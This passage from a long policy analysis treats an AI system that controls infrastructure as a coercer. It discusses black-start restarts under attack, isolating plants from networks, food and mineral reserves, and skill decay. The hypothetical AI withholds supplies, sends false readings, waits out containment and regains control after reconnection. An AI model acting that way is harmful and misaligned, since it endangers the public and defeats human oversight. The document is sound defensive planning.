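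Diesel could have kept more of the masts running, but filling stations and fuel depots generally need electricity to pump it, and someone has to be able to phone the driver. The April 2025 outage was short enough that most generators could run on the fuel already in their tanks. After several days, people would have no power for the fuel pumps, no fuel for the generators and no telephones to arrange either.

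At least one part of such a loop has to start by itself and keep running until another part is back. FM radio did this in Portugal, where it has few transmitters and the main ones have their own generators. The researchers found no apparent failures. A small battery receiver can play for up to 50 hours. Radio only works in one direction, so broadcasters can tell a town where to find water, but substation staff can't use it to call in. The institute's researchers suggest protecting a small national layer of large mobile phone cells in the same way.

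A grid that might face a coercer probably needs at least private telephone or radio links between the control room, the black-start stations and one fuel depot, with generators at both ends of every link and another for the depot's pumps. These would need to be ready from the first hour, because if a coercer kept the grid down for a single working day, most phone masts would be without power and every later step of the restart would be slower.

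### Restarting while somebody interferes

The Iberian operators restarted their grid with no opponent trying to stop them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know how a restart would go against one. Its RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), which ran from 2016 to 2020, aimed to let engineers restore power within seven days of a cyberattack too big for the utilities' normal methods (DARPA).

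The later tests took place on Plum Island, off Long Island, where the team built a small working grid and cut it off from the main one. Engineers from real utilities tried to restart it using new tools from researchers, while a third team kept attacking. The November 2018 exercise simulated a grid that had been without power for a month. The engineers had a diesel generator and two mock utilities, and their orders were to get power to one old brick building and keep the power on.

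Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that the teams had restored both utilities and the building after six days, and then an attack knocked out one of the utilities. The attacks continued, but the teams had power at the building again by the end of the seventh day. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*, written from the same visit on day six, describes teams that had synchronised the two utilities but were still struggling to keep them stable. The organisers then forced them to rebuild a large part of their network settings.

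The result shows that a very small grid can be restored under continuing interference with more than 100 people helping. It does not prove that a grid can be restored in a week under attack, because Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, had the attackers make things harder whenever the defenders got ahead, so that the engineers were almost certain to finish just in time. The attackers had also prepared ten days of trouble for a seven-day exercise. An engineer who attended one of the exercises told Energy Cast's *Intelligence Island* that his group spent a week there and "made very little progress".

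The engineers lost a lot of time because they could not trust what they saw. In 2018 the researchers spent a whole day looking for an attack that turned out to be a quirk of the grid's normal behaviour. Weiss has also described the opposite error, where a compromised system reports that a substation has power when it has none, so nobody thinks to restore it (DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021)). Some of the researchers' tools avoided this problem by ignoring the grid's digital signals and measuring the electricity directly. The organisers put inflatable dancing figures on the roof of the brick building, because the figures would stand up if the building had power and nobody could fake that signal through a computer.

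An AI system that used its control of a grid's software to coerce people would be well placed to send false readings. The people restoring a service therefore need some gauges that aren't connected to any network, such as a dial on the pipe or a lamp on the busbar, and enough staff to go and check them.

Whoever restores the service would also need a way to plan the restart without the usual software. DARPA says that utilities that lose this software have to spend weeks modelling tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University cut the modelling to minutes on an ordinary laptop. A laptop with this software is a cheap and valuable reserve, as long as somebody keeps it off the network and keeps its map of the grid up to date.

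By the last exercise, in October 2020, there were three utilities, and volunteers from power companies and the National Guard used the tools themselves instead of leaving that to the researchers. The US Department of Energy now runs a successor, Liberty Eclipse, in which more than 300 people recently spent five days on Plum Island under continuous simulated attack (Huffman (2026), in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*).

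The attackers in the Plum Island exercises could disturb equipment, but they did not control the spare-parts warehouse, the repair schedule or the ferry that brought the experts over. Even with the ferry, each visit took the teams an hour or two, and Weiss's team expected that in a real emergency the few available experts might take days to arrive. An AI system that controlled repair could make that wait much longer.

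### What CI Fortify requires

The most concrete official standard for this problem is *CI Fortify*, issued in October 2025 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency. *CI Fortify* sets two goals for operators of critical infrastructure. They should be able to keep critical services running for three months with their vital operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, cut off from the internet and all other networks. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely.

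CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, launched its own version, CI Fortify, on 5 May 2026 (WaterISAC, *CISA Launches CI Fortify*, 2026). It tells operators to plan for isolation lasting "weeks to months", and to assume that outside suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the operational technology (Cybersecurity Dive). These assumptions are also a sensible starting point for planning against an AI coercer, although an AI that runs the plant would have more access than CISA assumes.

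Joint guidance from Australia, the United States and other allies followed in July. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems* explains what full isolation requires. Vital systems cannot share switches, servers or storage with anything else, and nobody should be able to control their backup generators from an office network. Many plants also depend on small services from the office network without their operators noticing, such as the server that checks passwords or the one that sets the clocks. The agencies want operators to test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss the dependencies they share.

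The agencies rate separation by software settings as minimally effective and accept it only as a temporary measure. This weakness matters more than usual against a coercive AI, since whoever manages the network can change the settings back, so separate cables are better.

After isolation, people have to do by hand every automated step that relies on a severed connection. At the waterworks, that might mean driving out to read tank levels, setting the chemical dose from a printed table and telephoning the power company. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is just over four people at 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If three of the city's pumping stations need a person on site at all times, the waterworks needs about fifteen trained people for thirteen weeks. Few automated utilities are likely to have that many to spare.

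### Rebuilding from copies that people can trust

An operator needs to be able to rebuild because isolation can come too late. According to the Australian guidance, an attacker may already have done the damage or left something behind that acts after the systems are disconnected, or the operator may doubt that the attacker has gone. The ordinary backups may also be unusable.

Ordinary backups run automatically, often to a server on the same network, and new copies replace old ones. If the waterworks keeps ninety nightly copies and somebody tampered with its pump controls four months ago, restoring any of the copies would bring the tampering back. An intruder who can reach the backup server can also change or delete the copies.

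The directorate advises the operator to keep an offline, known-good copy of the firmware, settings and written procedures, and to test it. Firmware is the basic software built into a device, and a known-good copy is one that people have reason to believe is clean. Testing means rebuilding a working system from the copy, because a copy that nobody has ever restored may be missing something.

A "known-good" copy of the controls is much harder to identify when an AI system has run the plant for years. After an ordinary break-in, operators can look for a copy from before it. If the system wrote the pump settings and has revised them every week since, the last copy that people can vouch for may date from before the handover, and the plant may have new pumps by now. Operators can save a full copy before every handover and have engineers check and save a new one whenever the equipment changes. They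 can also keep a much simpler set of controls for emergencies. An engineer probably needs only an afternoon to check a program that keeps one pump running between two water levels, but nobody could check a program that optimises forty pumps against the price of electricity. The directorate expects the minimum working state to differ from normal operation and perhaps to include manual steps.

The guidance also asks operators to work out in advance which spare equipment they need and where to put it, since new controls need equipment to run on. Spares should be kept at the plant or with a crew who can reach them on foot, behind a lock that people can open without the AI system. If the AI system can send a spare controller to another city or mark it as scrapped, the operator cannot count on having it. A controller that has to contact its maker before it will run is also of little use to a plant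 that has just disconnected from outside networks. As the law firm Crowell notes, CISA warns about recovery steps that rely on a licensing server or a business network.

### If the coercer is still there after three months

The Australian guidance describes isolation as temporary, and the agencies wrote it with hostile states and criminals in mind. The guidance has three weaknesses against a coercer that stays.

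Isolating a plant from outside networks removes an AI system that runs it from a distant data centre. If the AI system runs on a server beside the control room, it stays connected to the pumps, and the operator has to rebuild the plant's systems first. An assessor should find out where the AI system runs, because that determines whether the service continues during the cutoff or stops until the rebuild is done.

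The joint guidance also recommends isolating in stages as the danger grows. In its example, a fictional electricity company first removes access for people working from home and disconnects everything only at the fifth and last step. This limits disruption and gives attackers fewer ways in early on. But an AI system that manages the network would see the first step and could act before the fifth. Against such a system, it may be safer to prepare quietly and cut everything at once, though the first week would be worse.

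The third weakness is that an isolated plant still consumes supplies. The waterworks with 75 days of chemicals will stop on day 75 even if it can stay disconnected for three months. The agencies expect operators in a crisis to compete for the same fuel, chemicals, equipment vendors and emergency specialists, so supplies that look adequate for one plant may fall short when every plant in the country isolates in the same week. Isolated systems also go without security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening inside them, and staff carry data in on memory sticks that they check with increasingly outdated scanners.

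When the three months end, operators can reconnect if people have removed the threat. Otherwise they have to stay disconnected, and the plant needs staff, parts, updates and supplies that it can get indefinitely without the coercer.

Suppose the waterworks isolates itself after the deliveries stop, with 30 tonnes of chemicals in store and the second supplier still bringing 0.4 tonnes a day. It draws another 0.4 tonnes a day from its store, so after sixty days it has six tonnes left. If it then reconnects and the coercer takes over the controls again, the city can isolate it a second time, but only for fifteen days. Gruetzemacher's warning against lifting containment too early is therefore more serious for people living on a reserve, because they would face the returning threat with less stock.

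The pressure to reconnect would be strong. Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue system shut out in this way would keep quiet, and that people would want their networks back after weeks without incident. A dormant copy could also wait for news that people were relaxing the measures. So a long calm is poor evidence that the threat has gone. He suggests that systems return in a restricted "safe mode" until people have checked them, and that restarting large power plants after a shutdown should require two people to prove their identity on site. The two-person requirement would also stop a coercer from using the restart to regain control of the plant.

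He does allow for some recovery before the threat has gone. People might restore the power but leave the networks off, which could be enough to contain a rogue system. That would spare people much of the harm, but the Iberian restart suggests that it is harder than it sounds. Grid operators need to talk to each other, and many of them rely on the networks in question. They could use dedicated lines instead. The joint guidance describes these for operators with scattered sites, such as a pair of fibres in a cable that carries nothing else, and advises treating any link owned by a telephone company as potentially hostile.

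### When people order the shutdown themselves

People can lose a service by switching it off as a precaution. In 2021 criminals got into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company responded by shutting down all 8,850 kilometres of pipe. The Australian Signals Directorate says the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, and uses the case to show how closely office and industrial systems depend on each other. The food companies that turned off their own ordering systems in 2025 made a similar choice.

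Colonial's pipeline was undamaged, but the company still needed days to restart it. The Iberian grid operators needed more than 18 hours to restore nearly all demand, even though the blackout was only minutes old when they began, neighbouring countries were ready to help and nobody opposed them. A government that cut power for some weeks to stop an AI system would start from a worse position, because the mast batteries would be flat, many generators would be empty and the neighbours might have shut down too. In the RADICS exercises, which assumed a month without power as a worst case, powering one building took a week.

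Gruetzemacher therefore proposes shutting down infrastructure only when the harm from the AI system is of about the same order as the harm from the shutdown itself. The harm from a shutdown depends on how fast the service can come back, and he notes that it grows the longer it takes to remove the threat. A tested black start and a practised rebuild both reduce it. A country that could restore water and power by hand within days could order a shutdown much earlier than one that would need months.

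An operator can test a restart plan by listing what each step needs and who controls it. They then strike out whatever the coercer could withhold and check that each remaining item is either in store or restored by an earlier step. At the waterworks, the diesel would probably fail this test, because the generator has four days of fuel and the depot that refills it needs grid electricity to run its pumps.

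## Choose what to hold

The waterworks now has a list of gaps and a limited budget to fill them. It could spend the same money on more chemicals, a bigger diesel tank, a machine that makes disinfectant or a month of training. The endurance formula helps compare these options, since a reserve can change only four things.

- It can add to the stock, as chemicals, diesel and tinned food do.
- It can lower the need. If the city repairs a leaking main, everything in store lasts longer.
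- It can raise the independent inflow, as a well, a field or a supplier with his own lorry does.
- It can shorten the rebuild, as spare parts, drawings and a practised crew do.

If a cutoff never ends, extra stock only delays running out, while needing less, bringing in more supplies and rebuilding faster can help end the dependence.

While the second supplier is delivering, the waterworks draws 0.4 tonnes of chemicals a day from its store, so each day that a better crew cuts from the rebuild saves 0.4 tonnes. It also saves a day's supply of diesel, food for the crew and everything else the plant uses, whereas storing an extra tonne of chemicals doesn't make the diesel last longer. Spending on a faster rebuild instead of larger stocks therefore makes more sense for services that use more inputs.

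Some reserves have more than one effect. A hospital simply uses up its diesel, but a farmer can use diesel to keep producing food. The table gives the main effect of each kind of reserve and its typical storage life in decent conditions.

| Reserve | Main effect | Storage life | What it depends on | Who usually controls it | Does it still help if the cutoff has no end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
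| Fuel | More stock | Diesel about a year, longer with treatment; coal for years | Pumps, engines, filters | Fuel companies, depots, governments | Only if people use it to start something that lasts |
| Food | More stock | Fresh food days, tins and dry grain years | Water, cooking fuel, transport | Traders, processors, retailers | No, but it can last until a harvest |
| Medicines | More stock | Often two to five years; some need a fridge | Cold storage, prescribers, patient records | Wholesalers, pharmacies, hospitals | No, unless people can make more |
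| Spare parts | Shorter rebuild | Years or decades; seals and batteries much less | The right model, tools, a fitter | Manufacturers, maintenance contractors | Until the last one is fitted |
| Hand-operated equipment and old plant kept usable | More inflow, shorter rebuild | Decades with maintenance | Operators, lubricants, and fuel for old plant | Utilities, which tend to scrap it | Yes |
| Seed and livestock | More inflow | Cereal seed several years, soybean seed one or two; animals need feed every day | Land, nutrients, water, draught power, farmers | Seed companies, breeders, farmers | Yes, if farmers can save seed and breed animals |
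| Tools that make tools | Shorter rebuild | Decades | Power, metal, cutting bits, machinists | Workshops, manufacturers | Yes, while metal lasts |
| Paper records and offline manuals | Shorter rebuild | Decades on dry paper, but the contents date with every change to the plant | Someone who updates them | Operators, software vendors | Yes |
| Trained people | Shorter rebuild, more inflow | Months to a few years without practice | Practice, pay, food | Employers, contractors | Yes, if they train others |
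| Services that cannot be stored (electricity, computing) | More inflow, from spare capacity | Batteries hold hours of power; a generator or server lasts years | Fuel or sunlight, parts, software that runs offline | Grid companies, cloud providers | Yes, if the source is local and people can run it |

An assessor should fill in the fifth column again for each real place, because custody varies more than storage life does.

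Gruetzemacher puts medicines alongside food and power among the priorities for surviving a shutdown. Medicines can last longer than their labels suggest. The American military tests old lots from its large stocks to see whether it can keep them. Lyon and colleagues reported in 2006 that 88 per cent of the lots were still good at least a year after their expiry dates, and that the average extension was about five and a half years. The drugs had been stored well and lots of the same drug varied, so a pharmacist can't just ignore the date. A laboratory that can test old medicine is therefore a fairly cheap way to make a stockpile last longer.

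Old equipment that works without digital control can be worth keeping. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of what makes places resilient to global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) point to Ukraine, where operators went back to manual control of the grid after Russian cyberattacks disrupted its digital systems. They add that more modern grids are less likely to allow this. A utility that replaces its last hand-operated switchgear saves on maintenance but loses a reserve that nobody had listed as one.

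Machine tools let people make parts for failures that nobody predicted. A spare pump shaft fits only one model of pump, but a machinist with a lathe, a drawing and steel bar can make shafts for many models. A small workshop cannot make microchips, however.

### What happens to farms without their inputs

The world's food stocks are too small for a long cutoff. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) puts them at about six months of consumption. A country that wanted to hold out longer would need new harvests, and modern harvests depend on things that a coercer could withhold.

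Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much food the world would still grow if a solar storm, a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere, a cyberattack or an extreme pandemic took down electricity grids everywhere. They fitted a statistical model to maps of yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil for wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They then lowered the inputs in the model to predict the new yields.

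They did this for two phases. In the first year, irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops at once, but farmers still have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide. From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticide are gone. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only added nitrogen.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks are gone |
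|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

García Martínez and colleagues cite the same study for a 37 per cent fall in wheat yields without industrial inputs, but that figure is for the first year, and 48 per cent applies to a long cutoff.

Losses vary widely by region. Parts of Central Europe would lose up to 75 per cent, while Africa would lose about 26 per cent on average, because many farmers there already use few bought inputs. The African estimate is less certain because the data are patchier and the model tends to overestimate yields where they are very low today.

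Crops differ in which inputs they need most. In the model, losing nitrogen fertiliser alone cuts wheat yields by as much as 45 per cent, losing irrigation cuts corn by 40 per cent, and losing machinery cuts soybeans by 36 per cent. Losing nitrogen fertiliser has little effect on soybeans because they can take nitrogen from the air. The model also predicts that rice grows better without pesticides, which is hard to believe and suggests that the maps do not always line up.

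### How far the farm model applies to a coercer

An AI system that withholds farm supplies would probably leave the grid running, since it needs electricity itself. Farmers might then still be able to irrigate, in which case the model is too pessimistic.

In other ways it is too hopeful. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people share out the remaining stocks and can still move them. They estimate diesel stocks at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, against farm demand of 111 million a year, so farms could run for about sixteen months if they got all of it. The calculation leaves the petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries burn diesel. If lorries took half the diesel, farms would have eight months' supply. A coercer that controlled the depots could deny them even that, and farms without fuel in their own tanks would drop to the second-phase yields in the first season.

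Fertiliser is in even shorter supply. The stock in the model is a year's surplus production, about 12 per cent of what farmers normally spread. A wheat crop needs most of its nitrogen in spring, so the country could lose much of a harvest if a coercer stopped deliveries for a few weeks at that time.

The model also has no data on seed, crop varieties or what farmers know. Moersdorf and colleagues think most of the missing factors would make the losses worse.

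An ordinary bad harvest is a poor guide to what a country should hold. According to *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026), a country's worst year between 1961 and 2023 typically cut its crop production by about 30 per cent, mostly because of drought, while global falls of more than 5 per cent were rare. A country with a 30 per cent loss could therefore usually buy food from countries that had a normal year. If an AI system controlled farm supplies in many countries, there might be no country with food to sell.

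### What imports would do

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, fed the second-phase yields into a model of the food trade. In the model, each of a country's exports falls by the same percentage as its yield. Most countries lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports. For wheat the usual loss is 20 to 30 per cent, though some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 per cent.

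They call this a minimum because the model leaves out export bans and lost transport. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes, eats 60 and sells 40. If its harvest falls to 60 tonnes, in the model it sells 24 and keeps 36 for its own people. If its government banned exports to feed its own people first, importers would lose all 40 tonnes they used to buy, rather than 16.

These studies also overlap a good deal, so their agreement counts as one line of evidence rather than several. Florian Jehn or David Denkenberger co-wrote every food paper cited so far, and several of their colleagues work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that Denkenberger co-founded. The trade model takes its yields from the farm model.

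### Remedies for food

The remedy with the largest effect is to feed people the crops that now go to animals and biofuels, which requires no new warehouses. According to García Martínez and colleagues, animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9 per cent goes to biofuels and other uses. Beef cattle need more than 30 calories of feed to produce one calorie of food. If all crops went to people, the calories available to them would rise by about 70 per cent.

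Eating the crops normally used for animal feed and biofuel would make food stocks last much longer. Suppose harvests fall by 45 per cent. If people go on feeding animals and making biofuel as before, each harvest supplies 55 per cent of their normal food and the other 45 per cent comes from stocks, so six months of stocks last about thirteen months. If they eat the feed and biofuel crops themselves, the harvest supplies about 94 per cent of normal (0.55 × 1.7), only 6 or 7 per cent comes from stocks, and the same stocks last more than seven years.

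Seven years is too optimistic for planning, because the calculation assumes that the whole world shares its food, although just five countries grow most of these crops. It also leaves out losses in milling and transport. Still, it shows how much longer a stock can last if people need less from it, which matters when they cannot enlarge it in time.

A change in the law could provide part of the food reserve. In 2022 the United States turned corn with enough calories for about 600 million people into ethanol, because the law requires fuel companies to blend in a set volume whatever the harvest. García Martínez and colleagues propose letting the requirement lapse in a crisis, which would create what they call a "virtual stock". The corn would still have to reach a mill, but much of it is stored in bins on the farms that grew it, which are harder for one AI system to lock than a central depot.

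Jehn and colleagues point out in the trade study that the livestock industry holds large stores of grain that people could eat in an emergency, and that cattle can live on grass and straw, which people can't digest. García Martínez and colleagues think it would be easier to stop breeding animals than to slaughter far more of them at once, because slaughterhouses and cold stores have limited capacity.

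Moersdorf and colleagues set three tests for new kinds of food production. The method must feed a significant part of the population, keep working while resources are scarce, and expand fast enough to be ready before stored food runs out. The last test is the rule that endurance must exceed rebuild time, applied to food. They mention leaf protein, which a village can extract from green leaves with simple equipment, and machinery that runs on gas from wood chips. Each would need a trial run long before a crisis to show how quickly people could scale it up.

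Growing food closer to the people who eat it also cuts the fuel needed to deliver it. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, model a temperate city of globally median size that has lost trade and liquid fuel. They combine gardens and open spaces inside the city with industrial farming just outside it, and choose the crops that give the most calories and protein per hectare. A city council could do the same for its own land to estimate how many people it could feed without long-distance lorries.

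### Why seed alone is a weak reserve

A sealed tin of seed is cheap and small, and the seed can multiply, so it could be a good reserve for a cutoff with no end if people also have what they need to grow it.

The first problem is seed, because many farmers in rich countries buy it new every year from large companies. Most corn is a hybrid, a cross between two parent lines. It gives one excellent harvest, but seed saved from it grows into an uneven and usually poorer crop. Moersdorf and colleagues doubt that there is enough seed of traditional local varieties to plant all of today's cropland. Modern varieties would still grow without bought inputs, but breeders selected them for well-fertilised fields, so they are more likely to fail without fertiliser.

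Somebody also has to work the land, and the farm model assumes that one ox or cow can work five hectares. At that rate, a 500-hectare grain farm that two or three people run with tractors would need a hundred trained cattle, along with harnesses, ploughs and people who can drive the animals. Cattle take years to raise, and modern breeds are not bred to pull. The paper also assumes that people could make and distribute enough tools, and says losses would be higher if they couldn't.

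The farmer also needs different knowledge, such as how to rotate crops, manage pests without sprays and save seed that will germinate. A few small farms still work this way, and the people who run them may be the only ones available to teach it.

A working farming reserve needs all of these together, probably on a small scale. A district might keep a few hundred hectares under varieties whose seed farmers can save, with beans or clover in rotation to supply nitrogen, and a few teams of working animals. Each harvest renews the seed, keeps the farmers in practice and reveals what is missing. Multiplying the seed and training other farmers from this base would still take several seasons, so the district would need stored food in the meantime.

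Some of the reserve may already be in the soil. The 2026 review by Jehn and colleagues suggests that the phosphorus in New Zealand's soils could last for years or decades with little added, and that the country makes its own nitrogen fertiliser. It also mentions Cuba, which kept going with little trade, fuel or fertiliser. The shortages caused Cubans to lose about five kilograms each on average in the worst years, in the early 1990s.

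### How quickly people lose a skill

Trained people appear in nearly every row of the table, and their skills can fade while they are still in the job. The best recent measurement comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), who studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

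That is about a fifth fewer, and each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, a few months of working with the AI was enough to make experts measurably worse without it.

People who learn a job alongside an AI system may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a test without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. For a reserve, this is worse than skills fading from disuse, because operators who never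 learned to run the plant by hand need full training rather than a refresher.

Older studies suggest that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots were rusty at handling the controls and scanning the instruments, but those skills were mostly intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 earlier studies of unused skills and found the same pattern. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was large, about 1.4 standard deviations.

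Staff who open valves by hand in a drill are practising the part of the job they are least likely to forget. The waterworks should also have its crew find a fault with the screens off, perhaps with one gauge that reads wrong. Such practice can prevent mistakes like the false alarm at Plum Island, where engineers lost a day.

### What practice costs

American rules bar pilots from carrying passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days. If the waterworks used a similar interval, each of the fifteen people it needs for its three pumping stations would run a station by hand for one day a quarter. That is sixty working days a year, a little more than a quarter of a full-time job. Monthly practice would take 180 days, or about four-fifths of a job.

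Drills in running the station by hand cost wages and some wasted power and chemicals, and a trainee may flood something. The utility also needs fifteen people who know the plant, while a fully automated one may employ four. Paying the other eleven all year would cost far more than the drills. It would be cheaper to train people from outside the utility, such as firefighters, retired operators or roads department staff, and pay them for their practice days, as countries pay army reservists.

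A skill is much harder to recover once the people who could teach it have gone. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because attackers might disrupt satellite navigation. It could do that after about a decade because other people had kept practising the skill, but a water company that lets a skill lapse might have nobody left to ask.

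### Minerals as cover for a rebuild

New pumps, transformers and controllers need metals, and a country that cannot refine them depends on whoever can. Of the stocks governments hold, minerals are the closest in purpose to a reserve against a coercer, because planners openly treat them as a way to gain time for building.

The IEA describes such stocks as protection against shocks while countries develop new sources of supply, and says they can't replace that effort. Its cost estimates assume stocks equal to six months' imports from the largest supplier. For all its member countries together, the running cost would be around $800,000 for gallium (a metal used in chips), almost $90 million for rare-earth magnets and just under $300 million for lithium hydroxide (a battery material). These figures exclude the purchase price, on the grounds that the owner gets most of it back when it sells the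 stock.

Six months is short compared with the time it takes to open a new mine. In a 2021 report, the same agency found that large mines opened in the 2010s took more than sixteen years on average to go from discovery to first production. Exploration and studies took about twelve of those years, so a mine that is ready to build might take about four years to start producing.

American planners use a longer period. *The Stockpile Gap*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the standard planning case for the National Defense Stockpile as one year of war followed by three years in which industry replaces what the war used up. In 2023 the stockpile held $912 million of materials, which would have covered less than half of the defence needs and 6 per cent of all the shortfalls in that case.

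*Taking Inventory of Critical Mineral Stockpiling*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems, reports that the US stockpile holds 14,000 kilograms of germanium, about half a year of American use. The metal is used in fibre optics and chips. The United States can't simply buy more, because China has banned exports to it and any extra purchase would take germanium from chipmakers who are already short. China's reported limits on foreign rare-earth stocks may have had a similar effect.

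For half a year's normal use of germanium to last through three years of rebuilding, rationing and supply from elsewhere would have to cut the draw on the stockpile to a sixth of normal use, or to an eighth if rebuilding took four years. That may be possible, since industry can recycle germanium and some products can do without it, but the stockpile would meet only a small part of normal demand.

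The Breakthrough Institute concludes that America needs mines and processing plants more than stockpiles. It argues that a stock big enough for a crisis of several years might take a decade to gather, and that the money would be better spent on industry. The IEA's costs suggest that some minerals don't require this choice, since the $800,000 for gallium would not build a refinery. The institute's case is stronger for materials that industry uses in bulk. In either case, starting a stockpile after the threat arrives could be too late if it takes a decade to build.

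### Which form to store, and who should hold it

A stock of ore is of little use to a country with no refinery. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that refining is the main bottleneck for rare earths, and suggests that America may need to store components or finished goods as well as raw materials. The IEA's rule is to store materials in the imported form that domestic factories can use without sending them abroad again.

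People should store goods in the least finished form that their own workshops can use. A country with a working electronics industry can turn gallium into many different things, but a town can't, so it should store finished controllers. These are ready to use on the first day, but each fits only one machine and goes out of date.

Some materials also spoil. Lithium hydroxide absorbs moisture from the air and keeps for about six months, while lithium carbonate lasts much longer. Gallium melts at about 30°C, so it can turn to liquid in a hot warehouse. Most minerals keep for years with ordinary precautions, according to the Breakthrough Institute.

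The usual way to deal with spoilage is to hold more of something that people use every day, use the oldest first and replace it. Companies can do this at little extra cost, which is why the IEA prefers them to hold materials with a short life. A government that stores the same goods separately has to sell them at a discount before they expire. But a company's software manages its warehouse, so a coercer that runs the software also controls the stock. A government store with a padlock and a card index is safer, and probably worth the extra cost for goods that keep well.

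The US president can release the defence stockpile only in war or a declared national emergency, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the stockpile was not designed to counter coercion short of war. If an AI system withheld one metal and asked for a modest concession, that might not seem like an emergency to anyone. The rules for opening a stockpile should therefore cover shortages, whatever their cause.

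### The case against productive reserves

The arguments so far favour reserves that produce something, such as fields, workshops and practised crews, over stockpiles that only shrink. But people have good reasons for mostly holding stockpiles.

Productive reserves cost more than stored goods in normal times. A tonne of grain in a dry silo needs little attention, while a workshop needs rent, power and a machinist who could earn more elsewhere. Farming that needs few bought inputs often needs more land or labour to produce the same food, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. A country that gave up fertiliser everywhere to protect itself from a cutoff would suffer much of the loss every year. Keeping such farming on a small share of the land makes more sense, but people would then have to expand it quickly when the cutoff comes.

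Skills and manuals also go out of date, and this is harder to check than the number of drums in stock. A staff list doesn't show whether the people on it could still restart the plant, and a manual may describe pumps that the utility has since replaced.

The most serious objection is that a productive reserve can come to depend on the system it was meant to replace. The workshop might buy a computer-controlled lathe that checks its licence online. The district farm's tractors might order their own spare parts, and the AI system that schedules maintenance might start to schedule the volunteers' practice days. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth about $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya. CNN reported that when the thieves tried to use the machines, they found them remotely locked. A coercer who controlled the same lock could stop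 farmers from using their own machines.

In their review, Jehn and colleagues find a related conflict for whole countries. A large, modern industry helps a society prevent a collapse and make replacements, while simple technology helps it adapt if a collapse happens anyway. They don't think any place can fully have both.

These objections strengthen the case for a reserve of fuel, food and chemicals. The reserve is also necessary because rebuilding anything uses up supplies. People have to eat while they plough, and a lathe needs steel and electricity.

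If the chemical the waterworks lacks is chlorine, it could buy a machine that makes disinfectant from salt water and electricity, as many real waterworks do. Replacing the 0.4 tonnes a day that the second supplier doesn't bring would take about 1.2 tonnes of salt and 2,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The city would then depend on salt rather than on chlorine deliveries, and a year's supply of salt is about 440 tonnes. That is a good exchange, because dry salt keeps as long as needed, while liquid disinfectant weakens within months. Without the grid, though, running the machine would take another 500 litres or more of diesel a day, and diesel is already the first thing the waterworks would run out of.

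Until the diesel lasts longer than four days, neither the machine nor the salt extends the water supply in a power cut. The waterworks should first buy enough of each consumable to cover the rebuild, starting with whichever runs out soonest. It should compare the price of each further day of stock with the price of a drill, a drawing or a spare part that shortens the rebuild by a day. Fuel will usually be the better buy at first, but drills start to look like better value as the tanks fill up.

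## Judge what the reserve does to the threat

The waterworks buys diesel, chemicals and drills in case deliveries stop, but having them may also affect whether deliveries stop. People who can hold out have less reason to give in, so a coercer gains less by cutting them off.

A reserve gives a city little bargaining power if both sides know it will run out before the city can replace the supply. Suppose the city can last 75 days and needs 90 to connect a new source of chemicals. It wins if the coercer gives up first. If the city is sure that the coercer won't, it may as well concede on the first day and avoid the rationing.

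How long a coercer keeps going depends on what it stands to gain and what the cutoff costs it:

Patience = value of the concession to the coercer / cost of denial per day

If an AI system values the data centre it has demanded at 50 units and loses one unit for each day of a cutoff, it has no reason to start a cutoff that it expects to last sixty days. If it loses nothing during a cutoff, it has no reason to limit how long it waits.

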